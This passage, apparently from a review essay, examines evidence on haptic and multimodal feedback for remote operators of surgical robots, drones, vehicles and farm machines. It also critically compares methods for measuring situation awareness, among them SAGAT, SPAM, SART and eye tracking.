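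In the two-handed experiment, none of the differences in performance between pairs of conditions remained significant after Huang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, although they claim superior performance. Twelve of the 20 operators had also taken part in the first experiment, so they had already practised with the wristbands. The clear gains were in the operators' own ratings of awareness and effort. One operator sometimes broke a cube in the right gripper when the warning for the left one started, which suggests interference.

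The simulation supplied exact contact forces and the breaking point of every cube, which a real robot would have to estimate. If the robot misjudged the material, the operator could feel a reassuring squeeze while the object cracked, and would have no raw force signal to check it against.

### What surgeons gained

The largest body of evidence on force feedback comes from robotic surgery. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, so the link is short enough to keep force feedback stable. Even so, until recently most surgeons operated without feeling the tissue. They learned to judge force by watching tissue stretch, but a steady pull changes little on the screen, so it is easy to overlook. Excessive force can tear tissue or snap a suture.

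*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) pooled 56 papers covering 768 people. It measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. A value above 0.8 counts as large. Haptic feedback reduced average force (0.83) and completion time (0.83), and improved accuracy (1.50). The gains depended heavily on experience.

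| People tested | Less force | Less time | Better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surgical training | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.87 |
| Medical training, at most a year's practice of the procedure | 0.68 | −0.24 (not significant) | 1.20 |
| Many years' practice | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.38 (not significant) | 2.78 (two groups only) |

The result for experts on force matters most for remote supervision, because professional operators would also practise for years. Experienced surgeons may already get most of the information from the picture. That fits the pattern across tasks. The benefit for force was largest (1.72) in threading catheters through blood vessels, where surgeons rely on poor X-ray images, and was not significant in cutting tissue under a good camera. An operator of an underwater robot in murky water might therefore keep benefiting from force feedback long after an operator with a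 clear view has stopped needing it.

Feedback that pushed the hand reduced force more than feedback to the skin alone (0.96 against 0.36), and combining the two reduced it most (1.39). Bergholz and colleagues excluded sensory substitution, so their results do not show whether surgeons need to feel force or could see it on a display instead. *How does the modality of delivering force feedback influence the performance*, a review of suturing experiments, did not answer that question either.

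The da Vinci 5, a surgical robot that the American company Intuitive launched in 2024, measures push and pull at the tips of its instruments and reproduces them in the surgeon's hand controls. Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025), in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*, analysed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons, most of them very experienced. The median force was 1.79 newtons with feedback off and 1.32 newtons, or 26 per cent lower, on the highest setting. This seems to contradict the pooled result for experts, but the surgeons chose the setting themselves and may have turned it up for delicate work or because they were careful by habit. Intuitive employees co-wrote the paper. The data did not include grip force or how the patients fared.

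Randomised tests avoid the problem of surgeons choosing their own setting, but those done so far are small and use animal tissue or models. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) assigned 29 novice surgeons to stitch pig tissue with or without the da Vinci 5's feedback, and reported better suturing with it. Intuitive also employed one of this study's authors. In *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023) had six people move grains of puffed rice with the Saroa, a Japanese robot that also conveys grip force. Their mean grip force fell from 2.14 to 0.63 newtons when feedback was on.

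Evidence from operating theatres was still limited in 2026. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) covered 13 rectal operations by one surgeon, who used the "off" setting for force feedback in only three. These studies are reasonable evidence that surgeons press less hard when they can feel the force. The makers also suggest that patients will recover better. This is plausible, since harder grips damage lung tissue in animals, but Kneuertz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can judge it without data on outcomes.

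### Warnings before a drone hits something

A drone pilot needs to feel an obstacle before the drone touches it, so the force has to be artificial. A computer estimates the risk of collision from the drone's speed and its distance from obstacles. The joystick then pushes the pilot's hand away from the most dangerous object, and pushes harder as the risk rises.

Lam and colleagues of Delft University of Technology developed an influential version, the parametric risk field, in *Artificial Force Field for Haptic Feedback in UAV Teleoperation* (2009). The field is a zone around the drone that stretches forward as it speeds up, so a wall beside the drone matters less than one ahead. A designer can adjust the field's size and shape, which is important in narrow spaces because too large a field would push the pilot away from gaps that the drone could safely fly through. Another method sets the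 force according to the time left before impact. Hou and Mahony compared the two methods in *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions* (2019) and found that participants crashed at similar rates with each. They went further and built a control that physically stops the pilot from giving a command that would cause a collision.

Even when the link is fast, a joystick that pushes back can push in only one direction at a time, so it is a poor guide between two obstacles, and the push disturbs the hand that is steering. *AeroHaptix* (2024) presents a wearable that instead warns the operator through 32 vibrating points on the upper body. These show the directions of several obstacles at once, and stronger vibration means greater risk. The designers first asked ten people to point in the direction that each vibration suggested, then placed the motors to match.

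Twelve people flew a simulated drone through tunnels with the wearable, with a force-feedback joystick and with no feedback. The wearable and the joystick both reduced collisions, with no significant difference between them. Pilots using the joystick often oversteered and swung from side to side, and they reported more effort and frustration. Some of this may be due to the joystick itself rather than its force feedback, because pilots used an ordinary game controller in the other two conditions and nobody flew with the joystick's force switched off.

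The camera faced forward, so pilots flying sideways or upwards could see little in their direction of travel. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about obstacles, pilots with the wearable reported more of them in those directions than pilots without it. The researchers also concluded that the wearable prevented more collisions when the view was poor, but their analysis doesn't support this because the benefit did not differ significantly between directions. The simulation had no communication delay, and the motors on the lower back also had to signal obstacles below the drone.

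*Hand-worn Haptic Interface for Drone Teleoperation* (2020) also reports a large benefit from vibration, which cut collisions by more than half. Vibration also helped in a repeat of the test with a real drone, flown in a room with motion-tracking cameras. Outdoors, the drone would have to detect obstacles itself, and the pilot would get no warning of a wire that its sensors missed.

Artificial forces can also represent things that nobody could touch. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Bernard (2025) made a control resist when an operator's command would strain the connections that kept a team of drones together. Twenty people tried it in simulation. They finished faster with the resistance when they steered one lead drone. When they steered the centre of the group, they found the control more intuitive and explored a larger area.

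## How is an operator's awareness measured?

Some of the devices described so far seemed to make operators more aware of the remote scene, but researchers measured this in different ways. Huang and colleagues asked people to rate their own awareness of the robot and the object. The AeroHaptix researchers paused the simulation and asked pilots where the obstacles were. The two methods can give different results for the same person, because operators don't know when they have missed a hazard.

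### Freezing the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows at a moment the operator could not predict. Endsley introduced it in 1988 for military pilots. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers interview experts about the goals of the job and list the information each goal requires. They turn the list into questions with answers they can check.
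2. The operator works in a simulator. At an unpredictable moment the simulation freezes and the screens go blank.
3. The operator answers a random selection of the questions from memory, and the simulation resumes.
4. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record of what was true at the freeze.

*Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London, summarises Endsley's current advice. Researchers should write about 20 questions, ask half of them at each freeze, and collect 30 to 60 answers to each question in every condition. A missing answer counts as wrong. Researchers should also report each question separately, because changes can cancel out in a combined score. If a new display raises knowledge of other cars' positions from 60 to 80 per cent but lowers knowledge of the car's own speed from 80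 to 60 per cent, the average does not change.

In the earlier example of a robotaxi that stops for people in the road, a researcher might ask the remote operator one question for each of Endsley's three levels.

| Level | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where was the person nearest to the car? | Ahead; left; right; behind; nobody was near |
| Comprehension | Why did the car stop? | People were crossing; people were helping someone on the ground; a sensor had failed |
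| Projection | If the car had followed its planned path, whose path would it have crossed in the next five seconds? | A pedestrian's; a cyclist's; another vehicle's; nobody's |

Mutzenich pointed out that an operator who correctly reports no risk, for example by answering "nobody", can score zero on a test that gives credit only for naming hazards.

Good questions for measuring awareness are hard to write. Mutzenich wrote 48 for a set of 16 driving videos and tried them on 12 people. Sixteen of the questions were so easy that almost everyone got them right. One asked why the sun might be a hazard, which viewers could answer without seeing the video. Another asked what was unusual about a bus stop. The expected answer was that a car had parked in it, but some people answered that it was a wooden hut, which was also true. Researchers also disagree about which level of awareness a question tests.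 One team treated the distance to the next turn as comprehension, while another treated the time to the next turn as projection, so scores for a single level are hard to compare between studies.

Critics have objected that SAGAT tests memory and that the freeze disrupts the work under study. Endsley responded with experiments, published in 1995, in which pilots could still report what they knew five or six minutes after a freeze, and the interruption didn't make them fly worse. Researchers can't freeze a real robotaxi in traffic, however, so the method needs a simulator or a recording. Blanking the screens also removes information that operators normally rely on, and an operator who can't remember a car's speed but can find it at a glance may be aware enough for the job.

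### Questions while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while their screens stay on. Francis Durso, an American psychologist, and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s for air traffic controllers. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The time taken to accept measures workload. The operator then sees or hears a question such as "Is the cyclist ahead of the van or behind it?", and the time taken to answer correctly measures awareness. Someone who already knows will answer at once, someone who knows where to look will take a little longer, and someone who has lost track will have to search.

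SPAM suits real operations better than SAGAT, but its scores are harder to interpret. Operators accept questions in their calmer moments, so the test may miss the moments when their awareness is worst. A question about a cyclist can draw the operator's attention to one they had overlooked. A slow answer can also mean the operator was busy steering rather than unaware. Researchers have to report wrong answers alongside response times, or people who guess quickly will look well informed.

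*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM across 243 studies. SAGAT detected differences between test conditions in 94 per cent of cases and SPAM in 64 per cent. The two predicted performance about equally well. Endsley invented SAGAT, so she is not a neutral judge. The 94 per cent figure is also suspiciously high, since some of the displays tested presumably make no difference and journals tend not to publish those results. That bias should affect both methods, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure, although differences between the studies may explain some of it.

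Later work also favours SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) covered 14 earlier reviews and 38 measures. It found the most evidence of validity for SAGAT and little for most of the other measures. It also found concerns about SAGAT's usability.

### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the British researcher R. M. Taylor published in 1990, asks operators to judge their own awareness after the task. In the full version they rate ten items from 1 to 7. Three items concern understanding: how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. Four concern the supply of attention, such as how well they concentrated and how much capacity they had to spare. Three concern the demand on attention, meaning how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was. The score is

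SART = Understanding + Supply − Demand

and can range from −14 to 46. The invented ratings below show how it can mislead.

| | Understanding | Supply | Demand | SART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 15 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Operator B | 9 | 26 | 10 | 25 |

Operator B understood far less but was more alert, and in the formula alertness offsets the lack of understanding. Demand causes a similar problem, because an operator who understands a busy junction perfectly will score lower than one who understands an empty road equally well. Researchers who use SART should therefore publish the three parts as well as the total.

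SART also depends on people recognising gaps in their awareness. When Endsley and colleagues used it alongside SAGAT in 1998, SART scores followed people's confidence in their awareness more closely than their actual knowledge. Confidence is itself worth measuring, because confident mistakes are dangerous. In a 2011 experiment that Mutzenich cites, overconfident fighter pilots survived fewer simulated missions. In one of her experiments, Mutzenich gave credit only for answers that were both correct and confident. This scoring removes lucky guesses, but it penalises operators who are right but cautious, and it scores a confident wrong answer the same as an honest "I'm not sure".

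SART remains popular because it is cheap, needs no simulator and can be completed after a real shift, but that doesn't make it adequate for every setting. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon reviewed SAGAT, SART and other techniques for use in military command and control, where a lack of awareness may lead troops to fire on their own side. Salmon found no valid and reliable technique designed for that work.

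Many studies add the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It measures workload, not awareness. Operators rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the original version, they also compare all 15 pairs of these and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each rating then counts in proportion to how often the operator chose that item. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings.

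The index can show whether a display improves awareness only by exhausting the operator. But a low workload score is ambiguous on its own, because the display may make the scene easy to follow or the operator may have stopped trying to follow it. Poor awareness can itself be tiring. Mutzenich cites a 2013 study by Desai and colleagues in which people reported more workload when they were less aware, perhaps because they had to work harder to keep track.

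### Eye movements and other signals from the body

Questions and ratings sample awareness at a few moments, while an eye tracker records gaze continuously and doesn't interrupt the operator. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest and measure how soon the operator's eyes reach a hazard, how often they return to it and how long they stay.

Eye-tracking records are better evidence of what an operator missed than of what the operator understood. An operator who never looked near the feed from the fourth car almost certainly missed the details on it. But a two-second look at a cyclist doesn't establish whether the operator was judging the cyclist's speed or thinking about something else, and a long look can also be a sign of confusion. Eye movements tend to be more closely related to performance in realistic simulations than in simplified ones, so a result from a short video may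 not apply to a control room.

Heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity also vary with mental effort, but other things affect them too, such as screen brightness for the pupils and stress for the heart. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviewed studies that compared bodily signals with SAGAT, SPAM and SART, because it was unclear which signals could replace those measures. None of these signals shows what an operator believes about the scene. Their most plausible use is to warn that an operator has become drowsy or overloaded.

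### Time to notice a fault

Performance measures record what operators do rather than what they know. A researcher might stop a simulated car's lidar from updating and time how long the operator takes to report the fault. Other common measures are collisions, correct interventions and the time taken to finish a rescue.

Operators who never notice a fault have no detection time, and leaving them out of the average can make the worse display look better. Suppose ten operators use one display and all notice the fault, after 12 seconds on average. With a second display, six operators notice it, after 8 seconds on average, and four never do. The second display is clearly worse, but its average is better. Researchers therefore have to report the share of missed faults next to the average time.

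Planted faults also come far more often than real ones. Someone who has met five in an hour will be watching for the sixth, whereas a fleet operator may go weeks without seeing a real one. Performance also depends on things other than awareness. An operator who stops the car at every alert will avoid collisions without understanding any of the alerts, and one who understands the scene perfectly can still hit a fence because the link is slow.

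### Does awareness predict performance?

Designers have reason to measure awareness as well as performance, because the two are related. In Endsley's comparison, the average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that these averages were too high. Endsley had included only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, on the grounds that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers, which reported 241 correlations between awareness and performance, and found that Endsley had excluded 124 of them. When they included all 241, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

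Endsley had also counted a paper as full support for a measure if at least one of its correlations was significant. The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations for each measure. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that, if the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 80 per cent. Most papers would therefore count as full support, even though most individual tests would not reach significance. The critique did not cover Endsley's figures for sensitivity.

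Bakdash (2021) then led a larger meta-analysis, of 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, so measured awareness accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash's team concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 265 effects from 87 studies, described the link with performance as moderate and positive. The two findings may be similar, since researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate.

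A weak average correlation could mean that awareness matters little, or that many studies measured it badly, with questions unrelated to the task. Either way, higher SAGAT scores don't show that a tactile belt prevents crashes, so its designer has to test for that separately.

Some critics doubt that awareness explains anything. John Flach, an American psychologist, warned in 1995 that investigators can reason in a circle, concluding that an operator lost awareness because the operator responded wrongly, then blaming the wrong response on the loss of awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that situation awareness is a folk model, an everyday phrase that relabels the failure without explaining it. They thought no evidence could show the label to be wrong, because it fits almost any accident.

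Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness is distinct from performance because researchers can check what a person knows against the facts. People can understand a situation and still choose badly, or do well by luck without understanding it. They also argued that claims about awareness can be disproved, because a measure of it might fail to predict anything.

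The reply from Parasuraman and his colleagues answers the charge of circularity when someone has measured awareness independently, but not when an accident report infers a loss of awareness from the crash alone. The investigators of the 2002 robot rescue accident had better evidence, because they knew which way the operator thought the camera was facing. Parasuraman and his colleagues rest their case on prediction, so it depends on the strength of the correlations, and a correlation of 0.26 is modest support.

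### Joining a scene midway

Endsley described awareness as knowledge that builds up during a mission, but a remote operator who answers a robotaxi's request starts with none. Yet under British guidelines from 2020, which Mutzenich cites, remote operators should match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car.

To check this, a researcher would have to start timing when the operator connects. Some operators could see the scene for 5 seconds before the screens went blank, and others for 10, 20 or 40. Their answers would show how quickly awareness grows and when it levels off. The traffic-video study by Lu and colleagues used a similar method.

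Mutzenich also reviewed times from other studies. Drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of developing hazards, and people in simulations took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over the driving. Novices can need 8 seconds longer than experienced drivers. In early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, operators who met a problem first looked around with the cameras, which added a fixed 18 seconds before they could drive on. These times come from varied tasks, so none can safely be used as the time to allow a robotaxi operator, who also has to work out which street the car is in.

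In the first of Mutzenich's own experiments, ten drivers watched eight videos filmed from a car, then described what was happening and what would happen next. One person reported 90 per cent less than another. A few didn't mention an abandoned refuse truck on the verge, although its driver might have been walking in the road ahead. Some thought the car was going faster than it was. People also filled gaps with what usually happens on the road. They described checking mirrors and signalling, which the video could not have shown, and one expected to find a crash because she had seen an ambulance. Such guesses are often useful, but they are most likely to be wrong in an edge case, the unusual situation that makes a car request help.

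She then asked 94 people a revised version of her 48 questions. If perception, comprehension and projection were separate abilities, people who did well on one perception question should have tended to do well on the others. Instead, the answers fell into four groups by subject: the layout of the scene, hazards, driving manoeuvres and other road users. This suggests that people build the three levels together. The grouping is tentative because 94 people is a small sample for 48 questions. The group for other road users contained only three questions, two of them about the refuse truck, so it may reflect one memorable video.

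The same experiment tested whether a rear view helps. Viewers watched some videos with a mirror-like picture of the road behind in the top left corner and others without it. Mutzenich expected the rear view to improve awareness, but people answered worse with it. None of her questions were about things visible only behind the car, because viewers without the rear view could not have answered them. The test could therefore detect harm from the rear view but not its main benefit. The result still supports the point that an extra view takes attention away from the first one.

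In another experiment, 52 people watched 360-degree driving videos and chose what the car should do. They decided faster and more accurately with a headset than with a monitor. Headset users looked around by turning their heads, while monitor users had to move the picture with a mouse, which may explain some of the difference in speed. All of these viewers were watching recordings. Mutzenich cites evidence that people detect hazards more slowly when driving than when only watching, so her results may overstate how well an operator who has to steer would do.

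In her last study, five operators remotely drove a pallet truck in a warehouse. At one point, a pop-up message covered the picture from the camera on the forks, so the operator lost sight of the load.

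## Do touch and sound signals make remote supervisors more aware?

The pop-up message in Mutzenich's warehouse hid the load from the operator. A vibration or a tone can't cover the picture, so it might add information without hiding any. The signal may help the operator notice sooner that something has happened, or understand better what is going on. When the robotaxi stops for people in the road, a buzz could make the operator look two seconds earlier without making it clearer whether someone is hurt. Researchers often call both effects "awareness", but the evidence for faster noticing is much better than the evidence for better understanding.

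### A vest for watching cars and drones

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a vibrating vest on 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University in England. The vest has 20 vibration points on the front and 20 on the back. Participants monitored a simulated self-driving car in some trials and a simulated drone in others. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles or drones closed in at 15 metres per second. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, then said how many were coming, from where and in what order. After each trial, they rated their awareness with SART and workload with NASA-TLX.

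Every participant used three displays. The visual display showed four camera feeds on large monitors, the haptic display used only the vest, with the monitors off, and the combined display used both. Eight vehicles surrounded the car, and when one approached, the vest vibrated for one second on the wearer's back to mark its direction. The drone had 14 others around it at three heights, so the vest also vibrated on the upper chest for a drone above or on the abdomen for one below.

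| Vehicle and display | Awareness | Understanding | Supply | Demand | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, visual only | 21.28 | 4.99 | 4.50 | 3.90 | 4.74 |
| Car, haptic only | 23.69 | 5.27 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Car, combined | 25.45 | 5.88 | 4.72 | 3.70 | 4.81 |
| Drone, visual only | 15.98 | 4.30 | 5.09 | 5.76 | 5.44 |
| Drone, haptic only | 21.52 | 4.95 | 5.17 | 4.67 | 5.53 |
| Drone, combined | 21.52 | 5.09 | 5.50 | 5.26 | 5.79 |

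The scores for understanding, supply and demand are averages per question. Wang and colleagues used ten-point ratings, so the awareness total can range from −23 to 67, which is wider than in the usual seven-point version.

Across the two vehicles, awareness was about 0.8 standard deviations higher with either haptic display than with the cameras alone. The gain looks larger for the drone, but the difference between the vehicles was not significant. Only the combined display reliably raised the understanding score. Workload did not change reliably, but its average was highest with the combined display for both vehicles, and a study of 18 people can easily miss a small increase. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the vest improves awareness without extra effort is therefore too strong.

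Oddly, people rated themselves more aware with the monitors off than with four camera feeds. The task partly explains this, because the vest's vibrations directly supplied the answers. Each vibration stood for one approaching vehicle, so the wearer could count the vehicles, tell their direction from where on the body the vibrations came, and tell their order from the sequence. On the monitors, the vehicles seemed to move almost together because they set off only a fraction of a second apart. The drone's cameras may also have had a blind spot. They faced forwards, backwards, up and down, so if each covered 120 degrees, as on the car, a drone approaching from the side at the same height could have stayed out of view.

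SART's questions probably added to the measured effect. Two of its three questions on understanding ask how much information people had and how good it was, and a vest that points to hazards is bound to raise both ratings. For the drone, more than half of the 5.5-point gain with the vest alone came from lower ratings of demand. Someone who no longer has to scan four feeds may well find the situation simpler without necessarily knowing more about it.

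The experiment could not test whether the vest helps people notice a hazard, because the tone announced every hazard in all three conditions. It also put no one under time pressure, since participants could take as long as they liked to answer. A vehicle closing from 50 metres at 15 metres per second arrives in a little over three seconds. Three one-second vibrations take about as long to play, so a real operator might still be feeling the last one when the first vehicle hit.

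Participants' spoken answers would be better evidence than their self-ratings. The researchers collected these answers and timed the key presses, but the paper reports neither how accurate people were nor how long they took, so the conclusions here rest on self-ratings alone. Two related papers by the same team may contain the accuracy figures.

### Noticing sooner

Researchers who design drone control stations have tested alerts that use several senses since the early 2000s. *Baseline and Multimodal UAV GCS Interface Design* (Giang, Masnavi and colleagues, 2011) reviewed this work for the Canadian military. In two of the experiments, by Gloria Calhoun and colleagues, participants kept a simulated drone on course with a stick and throttle while responding to alerts.

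The 2003 experiment put a vibrating motor on each wrist. The left one signalled ice, the right one an overheating part, and both together a request for information. Participants answered the requests faster with vibration than without it. Vibration made no difference for the two warnings, which already came with a sound and a visual signal. Touch may help most when it replaces another signal, but the difference could also be because the requests used two motors and the warnings used one. Giang and colleagues describe the signal that vibration replaced as a sound in one place and as a visual signal in another, so it isn't clear whether touch outperformed hearing or sight. Vibration did not improve participants' flying.

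In 2004, Calhoun's team used both vibration motors for every critical alert. Adding a sound or a vibration to a visual alert improved performance, and the sound worked as well as the vibration, even when people had more to listen to.

Results from remote driving are similar. Kallioniemi, Burova and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Warnings in Remote Operation*, had 24 people, 17 of whom held lorry licences, drive a simulated armoured vehicle along a forest road with slippery patches. Everyone drove in eight conditions: one with no added warning, and one for each possible combination of an on-screen icon, a tone and a shaker under the seat, used alone or together. The warning was weak when the system detected a slippery patch and stronger once the wheels were slipping. The researchers estimated how likely drivers were to ease off the accelerator within two seconds of the start of a slip.

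| Added warning | Chance of easing off |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Vibration | 41% |
| Sound | 45% |
| Icon | 45% |
| Sound and vibration | 43% |
| Sound and icon | 47% |
| Vibration and icon | 49% |
| All three | 58% |

Any single warning helped, and a second one added little. All three together worked best, although the way their effects combined could be due to chance. Even with all three, drivers did not ease off in about two out of five slips.

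Vibration was the weakest single warning, perhaps because the shaker also reproduced the vehicle's ordinary vibrations. One experienced machine operator liked the signal but thought it would be very hard to tell apart from the vibrations in a real vehicle. This problem arises when the same device reproduces the feel of the road and gives warnings, so an operator whose chair is otherwise still would not have it.

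Drivers' preferences were a poor guide to which signals worked. In interviews, 58 per cent disliked the sound and only 4 per cent disliked the vibration, yet the sound changed their driving at least as much as the vibration did. Sound alone also caused more frustration than the icon alone. Kallioniemi and colleagues recommend an icon with vibration, with sound added only for the most urgent warnings. That is a sensible compromise for someone who has to use the system all day, though using all three would be the better choice based on the driving data alone.

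Supervising farm machines is closer to remote monitoring, since the supervisors often have other work to do. For a University of Manitoba doctoral thesis, *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) seated 25 people in a tractor cab with two monitors. They used the upper monitor to search the internet for answers to farming questions while a simulated crop sprayer ran on the lower one. When the sprayer developed a fault, a visual alert appeared with either a sound or a vibration, and the participant pressed a button to acknowledge it.

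Ezeagba reports that people responded faster to the alert with vibration when the cab was quiet, and equally fast to both alerts when a recording of a combine harvester played at 78 decibels. But the average times in the thesis show almost the same advantage for vibration in both conditions, 34 milliseconds in the quiet cab (2,464 against 2,498) and 36 milliseconds in the noise (2,452 against 2,488). Whichever is right, a difference of about 1.4 per cent has little practical value. An earlier study by Edet and Mann (2021) found that people responded fastest to visual alerts with vibration when there was tractor noise, whereas Ezeagba reports no advantage for vibration in noise.

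Eye tracking suggests that most of the two and a half seconds passed after people had looked at the alert. The 16 people with usable recordings looked at it in less than half a second on average, with no significant difference between sound and vibration, and pressed the button about two seconds later. They presumably spent those two seconds reading the message, deciding and reaching for the button, so a more noticeable alert can do little to shorten that time.

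In a later experiment in the same thesis, people without farming experience responded significantly faster to the alert with sound. Whether people respond faster to sound or touch therefore seems to depend on who they are and on their surroundings.

Meta-analyses support the general benefit of alerting people through a second sense. Jennifer Burke and colleagues (2006) pooled 43 studies and found that people reacted faster when a visual display also used sound or touch. Touch helped most when people had several tasks or a heavy workload, as an operator with a busy screen does. Sara Lu and colleagues (2013) compared touch and sound as ways to interrupt someone doing a visual task, and found that people responded faster to touch when the message had low urgency. A meta-analysis of people in automated cars by Lan and colleagues (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that haptic requests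 to take over the driving worked better than visual ones when the person was doing something visually demanding.

### Events and gradual changes

Most of these signals marked an event, but a supervisor also has to follow things that change slowly, such as a drone drifting off course. Donmez, Graham and Cummings tested signals for both in a 2008 pilot study, which Giang and colleagues describe in detail. Participants supervised several largely autonomous drones in a simulation. An inflatable vest squeezed the participant when a drone was going to be late at a waypoint, and a wristband vibrated when one left its course.

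Each signal had two forms. In the continuous form, the vest stayed inflated until the participant responded or the drone arrived, and the wristband buzzed with more motors and shorter gaps as the drone strayed further. In the threshold form, the vest inflated for two seconds, and the wristband buzzed once for 0.6 seconds when the drone was more than 10 degrees off course.

People responded faster to course deviations with the continuous signal and to late arrivals with the threshold signal. A continuous vibration can indicate a deviation while it is still small, whereas the threshold wristband doesn't vibrate for deviations up to 10 degrees. A late arrival is a single fact, so a vest that stays tight adds no information. An experiment by Graham and Cummings (2007) that used sounds instead of touch had much the same result. Both experiments compared forms of a signal with each other, so they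 provide little evidence of how much either form adds to a good screen.

Participants in the haptic study preferred the threshold signal for course deviations even though it made them slower, probably because the constant buzzing of the continuous signal annoyed them. The session was also short, and over a long shift the skin adaptation described earlier might reduce the continuous signal's advantage.

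### Understanding better

Burke's meta-analysis found that sound and touch made people faster but did not reduce their errors, as one would expect if the added signals mainly help people notice events. Later meta-analyses suggest that the effect on accuracy depends on the message. Lu's team found that people responded more accurately to touch when the signal was simple and to sound when it was complex. Matthew Prewett and colleagues (2012) found that vibration worked well in place of a visual alert, but not in place of a visual cue that showed direction. They also found that adding vibration to a visual cue helped.

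Ezeagba tested understanding more directly in another experiment with the simulated sprayer. Alerts came through one sense at a time, and participants chose what each alert meant from a list of possible conditions and judged how urgent it was. They did best on both tasks with visual alerts and worst with vibration, and 84 per cent preferred the visual alerts.

The two vibrations carried different kinds of message, which may be why this result seems to contradict the Cranfield one. A buzz on the left of the back naturally suggests something on the left, but a buzz for a particular sprayer fault is a code the wearer has to remember. An operator with a screen can read the name of the fault, so vibration helps most by getting them to look.

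The best evidence that touch can improve understanding comes from people sitting in a self-driving car. In *Buzz Buzz*, a Rice University doctoral thesis, Pandey (2021) had people play Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself. Some of them felt vibrations whose pattern indicated which of several traffic scenarios was happening on the road. Pandey measured awareness with SAGAT questions at all three of Endsley's levels rather than with self-ratings. People who felt the vibrations answered more questions correctly and looked up at the road less often. They played the game about as well as the others and did not find the vibrations disruptive.

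For some of the questions, people had to identify the scenario, which the vibration had already indicated, so part of the gain has the same cause as in the Cranfield study. A passenger who looks up less often may also know less about anything the vibration patterns don't cover. That could be acceptable for someone playing a game in a car that needs no help, but an operator gets a request because something unusual has happened, and it is hard to design patterns for unusual events in advance.

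Sitting in the vehicle also matters. Passengers in a real car can connect a vibration with what they feel and see around them, whereas a remote operator has to find the right camera feed to interpret it. But a remote operator has no engine or road vibration to mask the signal. Pandey's participants watched recorded drives, so they probably felt little more of the road than a remote operator would. The result may therefore carry over to remote operators better than the setting suggests, although the participants were following only one car.

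A signal that speeds up a response can also make it worse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hong and Yang that found a trade-off between reaction time and steady steering with vibrations in the driver's seat. Signals to several senses at once can also confuse people. Benz and Nitsch (2017) tested 12 combinations of signals that gave directions to people controlling a machine remotely. According to Kallioniemi and colleagues' summary, combined signals do not necessarily improve performance and may make the directions less accurate.

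Kallioniemi's experiment could have tested whether warnings improve understanding. Each stretch of road had two slippery patches that looked normal and two muddy-looking patches that were not slippery. A driver who understood the warnings would have slowed for the slippery patches but not the muddy-looking ones. The published analysis covers only real slips, so it doesn't show whether drivers made that distinction. Drivers did say they could tell more easily when the road was slippery if the icon came with sound, vibration or both, but this is again a self-rating.

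A better test of the Cranfield vest would drop the tone and compare three groups: one with cameras only, one with a plain buzz for each hazard, and one with a buzz that also gives the hazard's direction. If the plain buzz helped as much as the directional one, the benefit would come from noticing the hazard rather than knowing its direction. The researchers would need to score answers against the simulator's record and set a time limit close to the three seconds a real hazard allows. They should also ask about things the vest does not signal, such as whether an approaching car has started to brake. If people wearing the vest did worse on those questions, it would be drawing their attention away from the camera picture.

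## How sensitive should an alarm be?

The vest in the Cranfield experiment vibrated only for real hazards, because the simulator held the exact position of every vehicle. A detector on a real car works from noisy sensors, so it will miss some hazards and raise some false alarms, for example at shadows. Its designer can trade misses for false alarms by changing one setting, but reducing both requires a better detector.

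### Scores and thresholds

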